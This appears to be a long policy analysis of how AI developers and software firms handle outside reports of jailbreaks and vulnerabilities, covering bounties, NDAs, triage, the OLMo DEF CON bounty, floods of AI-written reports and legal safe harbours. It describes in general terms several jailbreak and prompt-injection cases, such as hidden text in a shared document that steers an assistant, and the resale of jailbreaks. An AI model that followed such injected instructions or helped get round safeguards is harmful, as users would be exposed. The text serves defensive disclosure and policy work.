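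In 2024 legal scholars warned that fear of liability could discourage developers from documenting the risks of their models, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with frontier AI, but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start.

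The scholars' warning shows that the incentive is plausible, but it is about the records companies create themselves. OpenAI's testimony shows that at least one developer took liability for mass harm seriously enough to seek a change in the law. Neither shows that anybody left a jailbreak report unanswered for legal reasons. OpenAI also invites people to send it jailbreaks and pays for them, which suggests it isn't trying to avoid knowing about them. The essay gives no evidence about the legal thinking of xAI, the company that stayed silent.

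Silence would also be a poor legal strategy. Barton-Cooper has a copy of his email, and xAI's automatic reply is evidence that it arrived. A jury might judge a company that ignored a warning about chemical weapons more harshly than one that investigated and tried to fix the problem. Legal caution seems to better explain replies that thank the researcher without saying how serious the finding is. A simpler explanation for getting no reply is that no one is clearly responsible for the inbox. This also fits what happened to many reports that carried much less legal risk.

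The liability explanation is a reasonable guess. It would be much stronger with an internal instruction not to answer, or testimony from someone who worked on the inbox. Lawmakers could reduce any incentive to stay silent anyway by treating prompt handling of outside reports as evidence that a company took reasonable care.

### Changes each developer could make alone

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. A researcher would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe her work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or an agreed period had passed. She could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw at any time. This would be a small burden on companies, and Anthropic's hacking programme already works in a similar way. The phrase "general terms" would probably cause trouble, because a description that seems harmless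 to the researcher may be enough for an expert to reconstruct the method. Companies would need to respond quickly to her drafts, with a deadline so that they couldn't block publication by not replying.

They also want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics, so that habitual undergrading would be visible. But in biology, a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply might reveal which steps in making a weapon matter most. Developers could publish the general criteria and show the details only to vetted reviewers. They would also have to pay those reviewers, and might need to charge a small refundable fee to discourage hopeless appeals.

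The narrow scope of reporting channels is now a bigger problem than whether they stay open all year. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept reports of biological jailbreaks year-round, but neither has an equally well-developed route for chemical ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that other leading developers have no concrete route for any jailbreak. The cheapest improvement would be a reporting form that is open to anyone and offers no payment, with a named team responsible for it and a promise that a person will reply.

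Developers can already share what they learn under an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the public to know how much members use the agreement. Counting the jailbreaks shared, and how many recipients then blocked them, would help show whether a report to one member protects other members' users.

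### An independent clearing house

Their more ambitious proposal is an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks from anyone whose identity it had checked. Outside specialists would help it judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the developers a deadline to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay her a bounty, and release statistics on how long each developer took.

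Longpre and Appel had proposed a similar centre in 2025, and CERT/CC already does some of this work. FLARE-AI can help with the forms, but it doesn't test jailbreaks. A clearing house that tested them would have saved Barton-Cooper from contacting each developer separately, and xAI would have found it harder to dismiss a jailbreak that specialists had confirmed.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper say participating developers should fund the bounties, but they don't say who would pay for the staff, specialists and secure computers. If each developer paid for the jailbreaks found in its own models, the developers with the weakest safeguards would face the largest bills and have the most reason to stay out. With a flat fee, careful developers would subsidise careless ones. A fee based on revenue, with an extra charge for jailbreaks left unfixed after the deadline, would probably be fairer, though a company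 could still refuse to join.

Industry funding would also recreate some of the conflict of interest that the clearing house is meant to remove, since reviewers would depend on money from the companies they grade. Government funding would avoid this but might make developers more reluctant to cooperate. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after release because officials acted on a report of a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Other developers will remember this when asked to support a body that notifies governments immediately. Agreeing on a severity scale and notifying governments only above a certain level might reassure them.

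The clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks for some of the most dangerous requests, which would make it an obvious target for spies and criminals. It could delete the prompts once developers had fixed them, but it would need to keep some to check that old jailbreaks hadn't started working again. Even a well-run clearing house couldn't force a developer to act. It could announce that a jailbreak still worked after 90 days, but that would tell attackers which model to try.

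## Judging reports: the OLMo bounty of 2024 and the flood of 2026

A clearing house would need people to read each report and decide whether it described a real flaw, as staff at AI companies already do. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed accounts of this work. It describes, from the judges' point of view, an event in August 2024 at which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, invited visitors at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas to find flaws in its language model, OLMo.

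Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports, and the judges awarded $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money. The organisers had deliberately overstated OLMo's abilities in its documentation. To win a prize, a participant had to show, with supporting evidence, that the model fell short of a claim in the documentation and that the failure mattered.

### Telling a flaw from a single failure

Most reports were about getting past OLMo's safety filter, and many consisted of one prompt that had worked. The judges sent most reports back after a first look, most often because the participant had given an example of a known failure without showing that it happened systematically.

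A single harmful answer is weak evidence that a filter's documentation is wrong. Suppose the documentation says the filter stops 98% of harmful requests. Even if that is accurate, someone who tries 50 harmful requests has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). But if ten of the 50 get through, the documentation is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of that many successes would be less than one in a million if it were accurate. This reasoning works only if the tester reports all 50 attempts. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

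On the first day the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. The smaller prize kept people interested, but it also attracted many jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. One security engineer found these changes frustrating but kept talking to the judges and learned to demonstrate general failures. He won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

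### The time and knowledge that judging takes

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. They don't give the total staff time, but at half an hour each, 200 reports would take 100 hours, or about six people working full time for both days. The judges saved time by starting with quick checks and fully reviewing only the reports that passed. But they also ran what was in effect a help desk, and they think the event would have failed without those conversations with participants. An online programme with thousands of participants couldn't offer the same help.

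Some reports also required specialist knowledge. The judges had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance and whether an answer that was taboo in one country was harmful in another. Legal experts were available to help. The judges managed to assess every report partly because most participants were hackers with similar interests. The judges expect the general public to report a much wider range of problems.

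McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use of its model should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This could work for a research model, but a company that sells a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to stop answering medical questions just because it has no doctor to review reports.

Changing the documentation is also an imperfect remedy. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to support using the model for legal advice, then showed that it readily gave legal advice that was sometimes wrong. The judges accepted the report and added a statement that OLMo wasn't meant for legal advice. That may stop a careful lawyer from relying on the model, but its answers stayed the same, so under the definitions used earlier, the institute had accepted the flaw but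 not fixed it.

While processing the many jailbreak reports, the judges also discovered that the safety filter was set more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, though it could have blocked the answer outright. A company that closes each jailbreak report as a minor, known problem could miss a shared cause like this one.

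People are still working on the problems that the OLMo event exposed more than two years ago. The judges wanted a standard template for reports, and three members of the team later helped design FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form. Longpre and colleagues counted 22 kinds of information their form can collect, compared with 12 for Google's AI bounty and 11 for OpenAI's Bugcrowd form. The judges also wanted a public database of flaws, and the bill now before the US House of Representatives would create a central one. OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, which is a cruder version of the test for systematic failure.

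### New limits at Apple, GitHub and Google

AI-written bug reports were already a nuisance in early 2024. By 2026, an AI system could search a program for bugs and write up hundreds of findings overnight, whether or not the bugs were real. Several large companies responded by changing who could send them reports. Most of these reports concern ordinary software, but AI developers receive reports through the same platforms and face the same problem.

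Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Researchers who reach the limit have to wait 30 days before filing again, though they can request a higher limit at any time. Bynario, a seven-person team of security researchers, reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025, then used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks in 2026. The limit initially blocked the team when it tried to report five of them.

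One vulnerability Bynario found let someone with permission to view a Mac's screen remotely read protected files and then take full control of the computer. It could have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted Bynario. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, attributes the pressure on Apple's queue to unvalidated AI findings. But a limit on open reports also stops people who have validated theirs, and how soon they can send more depends partly on how quickly Apple closes the old ones.

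GitHub chose to judge researchers mainly by their record. In May 2026 it began requiring every report to include a working demonstration of real harm. It said it did not object to AI tools as long as researchers checked the results. In July GitHub (2026) announced that it would split the programme into a public tier and a better-paid private one, for reports sent from 27 July.

| Severity | Public reward | Private reward | Findings needed to join the private tier |
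|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

A critical finding used to earn anyone at least $20,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Private members also get faster replies. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they build a record on HackerOne, which is enough for someone like the student with the calendar attack, who has one good finding.

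Her bigger problem would be GitHub's list of things that users are responsible for. It includes prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool, because "the user decided to trust that content". In the student's attack, the victim does this by asking an assistant about a shared document. But someone who asks for a summary of a stranger's document is trusting the assistant to read it, not to follow instructions in it. GitHub does want reports of ways around its security controls, but only if the victim doesn't have to trust malicious content first. In 2025 it patched the flaw Rehberger had found in Copilot, which also relied on a programmer asking about a malicious file. A reviewer following the 2026 list could reject a similar report.

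Google went furthest when, on 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, such as the programming language Go. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had already warned in March about hallucinated bugs in AI-written reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It also began requiring proof with reports that month, but that wasn't enough to prevent the freeze.

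During the freeze, Google still accepts reports about its AI products through a separate bounty, as well as open-source reports about the software supply chain, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Other programmes have stopped paying. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) lists Intel and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, among those that suspended paid bounties. HackerOne paused payouts from its Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software. It said that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted (quoted in Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). The Node.js project, which relied on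 this money, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

### How many of the reports are real

Apple, GitHub and Google complained about the volume of reports without saying how many they had received. The curl project has been more open about its bounty, where more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities before the flood but fewer than 5% did in 2025, according to TechSpot.

That was the low point. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, their study of AI and software vulnerabilities, that by October 2026 curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing a high volume of good reports. At wolfSSL, which makes encryption software, the share of reports confirmed as genuine reached 97%. By June 2025, companies on HackerOne had already closed 886 reports from an AI system called XBOW and judged 72% of them genuine. "Written by AI" is therefore a poor reason to reject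 a report, and "the vast majority are invalid" may be true of one programme's inbox but not of the whole industry.

The number of real vulnerabilities has also risen. Organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. About 2% to 3% of the 2026 records credit an AI system, but most name no tool, so the share found with AI is probably much higher.

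AI developers seem to have published almost nothing comparable about the reports they receive. The best figure is still from 2024, when about one in six reports to Google's AI bounty led to a fix. Google has since moved AI flaws into a dedicated programme with clearer rules on scope and rewards, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid a record $17.1 million across all its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. Total payments are a poor guide to how many reports arrive and an even poorer guide to how many senders get no answer.

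### The arithmetic of triage

Every company that receives more vulnerability reports than it can easily review has to decide how many valid ones it is willing to miss. For example, a hypothetical company might receive 1,000 reports a month, of which only 50 (5%) are valid. If each report takes half an hour to review, reading them all takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs.

The company then installs an automatic filter that passes 90% of the valid reports and 10% of the invalid ones. Reviewers now receive 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones, and need 70 hours to read them. The filter saves 430 hours a month, but it drops five reports of real flaws before any reviewer sees them.

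The company would struggle to notice the loss. The five valid reports would be among 860 rejected ones, so a reviewer who checked one rejection in twenty would spend over 21 hours a month and find a valid report about once every four months. The company's figures would still look excellent, because about a third of the reports reaching its staff would be valid, up from one in twenty.

Filters become less useful as the share of valid reports rises. If half of the 1,000 reports were valid, the same filter would pass 450 valid reports and 50 invalid ones, which would take 250 hours to read. It would save much less time and miss 50 real flaws a month instead of five. Repairs, rather than reading, would also take up most of the time. If each repair took an engineer a day, repairs would take 450 working days a month and reading about 31. This is closer to the problem HackerOne described, which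 a filter can't solve.

The lost reports won't be a random selection either, because a filter based on reputation works against newcomers, who are finding a lot of real vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues found that among the CVE records from January to October 2026 that named a finder, 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit since 2018, up from 51% in 2025. Some of these first-time finders may have had good records on private programmes that the catalogue doesn't show. But a company that reads only reports from familiar names would probably miss far more than it used to.

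Companies can recover some of the lost reports by telling senders that a filter closed their report and letting them appeal once to a person. Suppose the senders of all five valid reports in the original example appeal, and so do a tenth of the others. Reviewers would spend 45 hours reading about 90 more reports, bringing the total to 115 hours, still less than a quarter of the original 500. More than a tenth might appeal, since an AI system can write an appeal as easily as a report, but the company could limit this by requiring a working demonstration. Appeals would also help when a person makes the mistake, as when someone closed Rehberger's valid Claude report within about an hour.

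AI can also reduce the work of checking reports. According to Lbath and colleagues, publicly available agents can now confirm or reject a suspected software vulnerability about as accurately as a human expert. Apple already uses AI to sift reports, although verifying one still takes far more human effort than generating it, according to TechSpot. For a model flaw, an agent could run the reported prompt 100 times and count the bad answers, which would settle whether the failure is systematic. Somebody would still have to decide whether the answers were harmful, which was the hard part for the OLMo judges.

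### Repairs take about as long as before

Companies don't seem to be fixing flaws more slowly, at least once a report reaches the right people. Lbath and colleagues looked at 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerabilities to software makers and gives them 120 days to fix each one. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

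Google's Chrome team is much faster. Its median time to fix vulnerabilities reported by outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 in 2025, and between 36 and 45 in 2026. When the report credited an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. The team was also handling far more work. The two most recent versions of Chrome as of early August 2026 together fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

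Cognition left Rehberger's questions about Devin unanswered for over 120 days. The typical software maker in the Zero Day Initiative's records releases a fix in less time than that, so ordinary repair times can't explain the silence.

But the medians cover only flaws that companies fixed, so they leave out reports that went unanswered. They also measure time from when the company receives the report, so if Apple's system blocks a report for a month, that month doesn't count. The Zero Day Initiative also has a reputation that gets its reports read, and none of the notices in the sample credit an AI system.

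The strain also shows in the share of reports that get fixed. The table uses figures Lbath and colleagues collected for reports sent to outside companies and projects.

| Sender | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's research team, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
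| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The three senders at the top sent small numbers of carefully chosen reports, while the others sent theirs in bulk. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the bulk reports are recent and the flaws differ in severity. Bulk reports also did badly before language models could write them. Within 90 days, Linux maintainers fixed only 26% of the bugs found by syzbot, an automated tester. Still, a trusted sender with few reports seems to have a much better chance of a fix, whether a person or an AI system found the flaw.

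Anthropic is the outsider here. By early November 2026, recipients had fixed the vulnerabilities in one in twenty of the reports it sent them directly, even though it is well known and well funded. A maintainer who can't keep up with Anthropic's reports will find it even harder to make time for a stranger's.

### Whether outside reports still deserve special treatment

For years, Filippo Valsorda told new members of Google's Go security team that vulnerability reports were special. Maintainers could ignore an ordinary user request, but they owed a security researcher a prompt reply, updates and credit, because the researcher was offering valuable insight and keeping it secret until a fix was ready. In June 2026, after leaving Google, he argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) that the reasons for this special treatment no longer held.

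Valsorda reasons that AI models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and that both maintainers and attackers can run them. A report therefore tells maintainers little that they couldn't find themselves, and keeping it secret protects users less because attackers can find the same flaw. Working out which findings are real is the hard part, and outsiders can help with that only if the maintainers already trust them. Valsorda says that going through a security inbox now produces about as many real findings as going through a model's output.

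He reached this view reluctantly. When curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month that summer, he at first thought the project had gone too far. A few days later, he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way for maintainers to protect users.

Good evidence supports part of this. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. Lbath and colleagues report that three software makers that ran AI tools on their own code shipped many times more fixes than before.

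But a company that could find a flaw hasn't necessarily found it. Bynario used ChatGPT, which Apple could also have used, to find a way to take over a Mac, and Apple doesn't appear to have known about it. Valsorda could reply that Apple should spend more time searching and less time reading email. That would be reasonable if Apple's own search covered everything outsiders look at, but in the meantime, ignoring Bynario would have left Mac users exposed.

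The argument is strongest for AI flaws that are easy to produce in large numbers. The OLMo judges came to a similar view of single-prompt jailbreaks within a day. FAR.AI has since used automated tools to find hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models with weak safeguards, so the developers of those models learn little from another one. They can run such tools themselves and should already know that their models are easy to jailbreak.

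It works less well for models with strong safeguards. FAR.AI couldn't find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone who has found one is offering knowledge that few others have. Secrecy also remains valuable, since using a leaked jailbreak takes no skill. The researcher may have to keep quiet for only days or weeks, because fixing a hosted model protects all its users at once, but secrecy still matters until then.

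Valsorda's claim about triage is also weaker for model behaviour. A maintainer can test whether a bug lets an attacker into a program without knowing anything about the person who reported it. Deciding whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous may require a pharmacist, a lawyer or someone who grew up speaking the language. The participant who questioned OLMo's legal advice understood what the documentation implied and where the answers were wrong. An AI model might have found the same problem, but only if somebody had thought to ask it about legal advice. Outsiders can also make triage easier by sending all their attempts and saying how many failed.

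Valsorda makes an exception for people the maintainers already trust, which would cover FAR.AI and probably Rehberger. The student doesn't have that trust, and her finding isn't especially rare, since a decent automated test would include hidden text in a document. A company that runs such tests regularly can fairly put her report behind its own findings. But similar tricks worked on many of the coding agents Rehberger tested, so a company should check that its own tests catch her attack before deciding it doesn't need her report.

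## What reporting costs an outside researcher

A company can close a report in a few minutes, but the researcher may have spent weeks finding the flaw and proving that it was real, usually without knowing whether anyone would pay her, credit her or reply. The best evidence on how researchers view this arrangement comes from ordinary software. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters (people who look for flaws in return for rewards) what helped and hindered them, then had 159 hunters rate the answers, and interviewed 24. The surveys date from 2019 and 2020, so the results may not apply exactly to people who test chatbots.

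The bug hunters rated slow or missing replies as the worst of 16 problems. Disappointing decisions, such as a lower severity rating than expected, came second, and unclear scope came third. The scores imply that a hunter would call slow or missing replies worse than duplicate reports about 63% of the time, and worse than legal threats about 82% of the time.

### Hours, fees and small incomes

More than half of the hunters in the larger survey spent under ten hours a week on bounties. Of the 115 who reported their yearly bounty income, 33 made less than $1,000 and 57 made between $1,000 and about $30,000. Someone who works five hours a week for $1,000 a year earns about $4 an hour. The typical beginner may earn even less, since Akgul and colleagues recruited most of this group from people who already had a published bug report.

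Researchers spend some of their time on chores such as setting up test accounts and solving CAPTCHAs, and more of it chasing replies. One interviewee who had asked a bounty platform to settle a dispute got an answer every two weeks and called the process "the biggest joke". If a flaw affects a dozen AI companies, filling in all their reporting forms can take another day or more.

Researchers also pay for access to the products they test. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, whose maker then stopped answering him. Many programmes pay nothing even for a valid report. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account. About half offered no money, and nearly a quarter had paused submissions. pwnkit keeps the underlying data private, so these figures are hard to check.

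### Suspended accounts

Someone who tests a chatbot for harmful answers has to send it the kind of request that the company's rules forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. The paper leaves out most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers.

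In the best-documented case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of existing works. The company banned him and the further accounts he opened to finish the project, and kept his subscription fees. The paper puts the cost of such bans at hundreds of dollars, which would deter an amateur, though it would only be a nuisance for a university laboratory. Losing the account is often worse, because a researcher may need it for all her other work.

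Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accuse companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. Suspensions of researchers' accounts don't prove that companies intend this, because a system that looks for misuse would probably suspend researchers and criminals alike for the same prompts. But the researchers still lose access, and in early 2024 Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they checked.

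They asked developers to extend the usual legal safe harbour to every kind of flaw and to add a "technical" safe harbour. The latter would protect researchers' accounts, either by having a university or similar body vet researchers beforehand or by offering a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vetting would work well for academics but could shut out people like Kuszmar, the freelancer who found Time Bandit by accident. Anyone could appeal, but only after the suspension had stopped their work.

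OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The broadest offer since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. It covers only AI systems the company owns or controls, so a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can't promise anything on the model maker's behalf. The announcement also includes no explicit promise about suspended accounts, which seem to be the more common problem.

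### What the law allows

Two US laws worry AI researchers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works.

In 2024 researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) argued that the lack of protection was likely to deter such work. Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, told the Copyright Office that the lack of protection discouraged testing for bias and for toxic or non-consensual content.

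The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, but mostly for reasons that help researchers. It concluded that the law probably doesn't apply to the methods they had described. Using a jailbreak doesn't bypass an access control, because the system processes it like any other prompt. Opening a new account after a ban doesn't either, because the researcher still logs in with a valid password. The office also warned that an exemption could imply that people without one were breaking the law.

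The office also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped any research. The petitioners cited the safe harbour paper, but the office pointed out that the paper named no project dropped because of the law and gave no source for its claim about the burden of suspensions. The office accepted some evidence that account bans hinder research. One team of jailbreak researchers had left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main tests partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. The office concluded that the real barrier is a company's control over its own service, which a copyright exemption can't remove.

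The petitioners called this a partial win. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says researchers now have grounds to dismiss a legal threat under section 1201, but still lack a formal safe harbour and could face claims under other laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration disagreed with the Copyright Office on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as breaking a lock, so a cautious researcher might still avoid that test.

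The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions to Section 1201 for the three years from October 2027. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) requires supporters of new exemptions to file their first evidence by 7 December 2026. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need examples of abandoned research, which were missing in 2024.

People who look for security flaws have more protection from criminal prosecution than those who look for biased or harmful answers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*), though the law firm WSGR noted that companies may still be able to sue (*DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*, 2022). In 2024 the department said it was updating its disclosure guidance to account for AI (Federal News Network's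 *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*). But when HackerOne launched its safe harbour in 2026, its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the charging policy still "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

Lawsuits against AI researchers seem to be rare, and the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed ranked legal threats second from last among their problems. But the survey missed anyone already put off by those threats. Six of the 24 interviewees said they wouldn't consider a programme without a safe harbour. Only about a fifth of AI companies offer one.

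### Lost credit and delayed publication

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. A researcher can submit a valid report and earn nothing because someone else reported the same flaw a day earlier. She usually can't check this, because the earlier report is private. Five interviewees suspected that companies sometimes trick bounty hunters to avoid paying. Four said it reassured them when a company added them to the original report, even without a reward. This takes the company almost no effort, though it may have to hide details of the first report.

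A company's claim that its own staff had already found the flaw, as Anthropic told Ayush Paul, is even harder to check. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each internal finding when staff record it, then reveal the text once the flaw is fixed, so that researchers could confirm the date of the finding. No AI developer appears to do this, and it may take more effort than most disputes justify.

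Delay also deprives researchers of credit. While a finding stays secret, the researcher can't use it in a job application or a conference talk, and someone else may publish first. Longpre and colleagues found that uncertainty about the rules leads some people to share results only with close contacts. That slows down other researchers. Bug hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues mentioned reading published reports more often than any other way of learning.

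### A simple model of the return

These costs fit into a rough formula:

Return per hour = (chance of acceptance × reward + value of credit − fees − expected loss from bans or lawsuits) ÷ hours

Credit stands apart from acceptance because a researcher can often publish a finding that the company rejected.

In an invented example, a researcher spends 50 hours on a flaw that would earn $5,000 if her report were accepted. Leaving aside credit and the smaller costs, she makes an average of $20 an hour if her chance of acceptance is 20%, and $50 an hour if it is 50%. At 20%, she also has about a 33% chance of earning nothing from five such reports in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which would be 250 hours of unpaid work. At 50%, that chance is only about 3%.

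Fees and risks matter less on average. Suppose a researcher pays $100 for access and has a 2% chance of losing an account worth $1,500 to her. Over 50 hours of work, these cost her an average of $2.60 an hour. A one-in-500 chance of a $50,000 legal bill would add another $2 an hour, but someone who couldn't pay the bill might sensibly refuse the risk.

The table, which is also invented, changes one thing at a time.

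| Situation | Chance of acceptance | Hours | Return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scope, every report answered | 50% | 50 | $50 |
| Company ignores 30% of reports, and she spends 10 hours chasing each of those | 35% | 53 on average | $33 |
| Unclear scope, and half her findings turn out to be excluded | 25% | 50 | $25 |
| She can also publish, which is worth $1,000 to her | 50% | 50 | $70 |
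| The same, but an NDA stops her from publishing | 50% | 50 | $50 |
| An AI tool does most of the work, badly | 5% | 5 | $50 |

When a report goes unanswered, the outside researcher loses any reward she might have earned and spends hours chasing a reply. She also doesn't learn whether the finding was weak or nobody read it. A rejection with a reason would help her judge the next flaw before she spent 50 hours on it.

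Unclear scope is the most damaging problem in this example and would be the cheapest to fix. If the company told her beforehand which half of her ideas it would exclude, she could work only on the other half and double her return, and the company would pay no more per accepted report.

If an NDA also covers rejected findings, it costs her the $1,000 whether or not the company accepts her report. To make up for that, the company would have to raise the reward by $2,000 if her chance of being paid is 50%, and by $5,000 if it is 20%. The raise would therefore have to be largest for the people who are least sure of being paid, who will often be newcomers. Hunters in the survey rated reputation among the least important benefits of bounties, so many of them would value credit at well below $1,000. An academic whose career depends on publications might value it at far more.

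The last row helps explain why there are so many machine-written reports. Someone who spends five hours on reports that are nearly always wrong can earn as much per hour as a careful researcher who is right half the time. The company has to read 20 of these reports for each one it accepts.

The formula leaves out the pleasure of the work and what people learn from it. Bug hunters rated learning almost as highly as money, and they learn something even when a company never replies. Many people would therefore keep going even when the expected pay seems too low to justify the work.

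### What else she could do with the flaw

A researcher who expects a poor return has other options, though the evidence on most of them is anecdotal.

Publishing a vulnerability at once is free and sometimes gets it fixed quickly. Lovable fixed its exposed chats within two hours of a post on X, after private reports had produced no fix in 57 days. But people remember the posts that worked, and nobody has counted the ones that companies ignored. Researchers who publish also usually give up the reward and may lose the protection of a company's safe harbour. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers in its terms to coordinate the timing with the company, CyberScoop reported. Publishing a jailbreak that still works is also the option most likely to hurt somebody.

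A researcher can go to the press or to a coordinator without making the details of a flaw public. BleepingComputer, like Kuszmar, failed to reach OpenAI, but it referred him to CERT/CC, which reached the company. A coordinator doesn't pay and may turn the case down, so this option makes most sense for someone who mainly wants the flaw fixed.

Selling a finding can pay far more than reporting it. The Mac takeover that Bynario found could have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market. Mozilla's 0DIN buys jailbreaks legally, for up to $15,000. Criminals would probably pay much less for most jailbreaks, since FAR.AI found one that worked on Grok for $24. One bug hunter told Akgul and colleagues that he was more tempted to exploit bugs himself when programmes frustrated him. One remark doesn't show how many people act on that temptation, and those who do have good reason not to mention it in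 a survey.

Contract work removes most of the uncertainty, because the company pays for the project whether or not the tester finds anything. The company also decides what to test. OpenAI picks members of its red-teaming network through applications, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, so few could live on the pay. Contractors often lack employee benefits. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that many have no mental health cover from an employer, although the job can involve reading disturbing material for hours.

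Access to this work can be fairly open. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack one of its safeguards, mostly through a public application, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An earlier Claude model scored applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted those with the highest scores. This reduces the role of personal connections, which researchers told Longpre and colleagues could decide who got into such programmes. Some applicants to other programmes never heard back, so researchers who apply because a company ignored their report may find that it ignores their application too.

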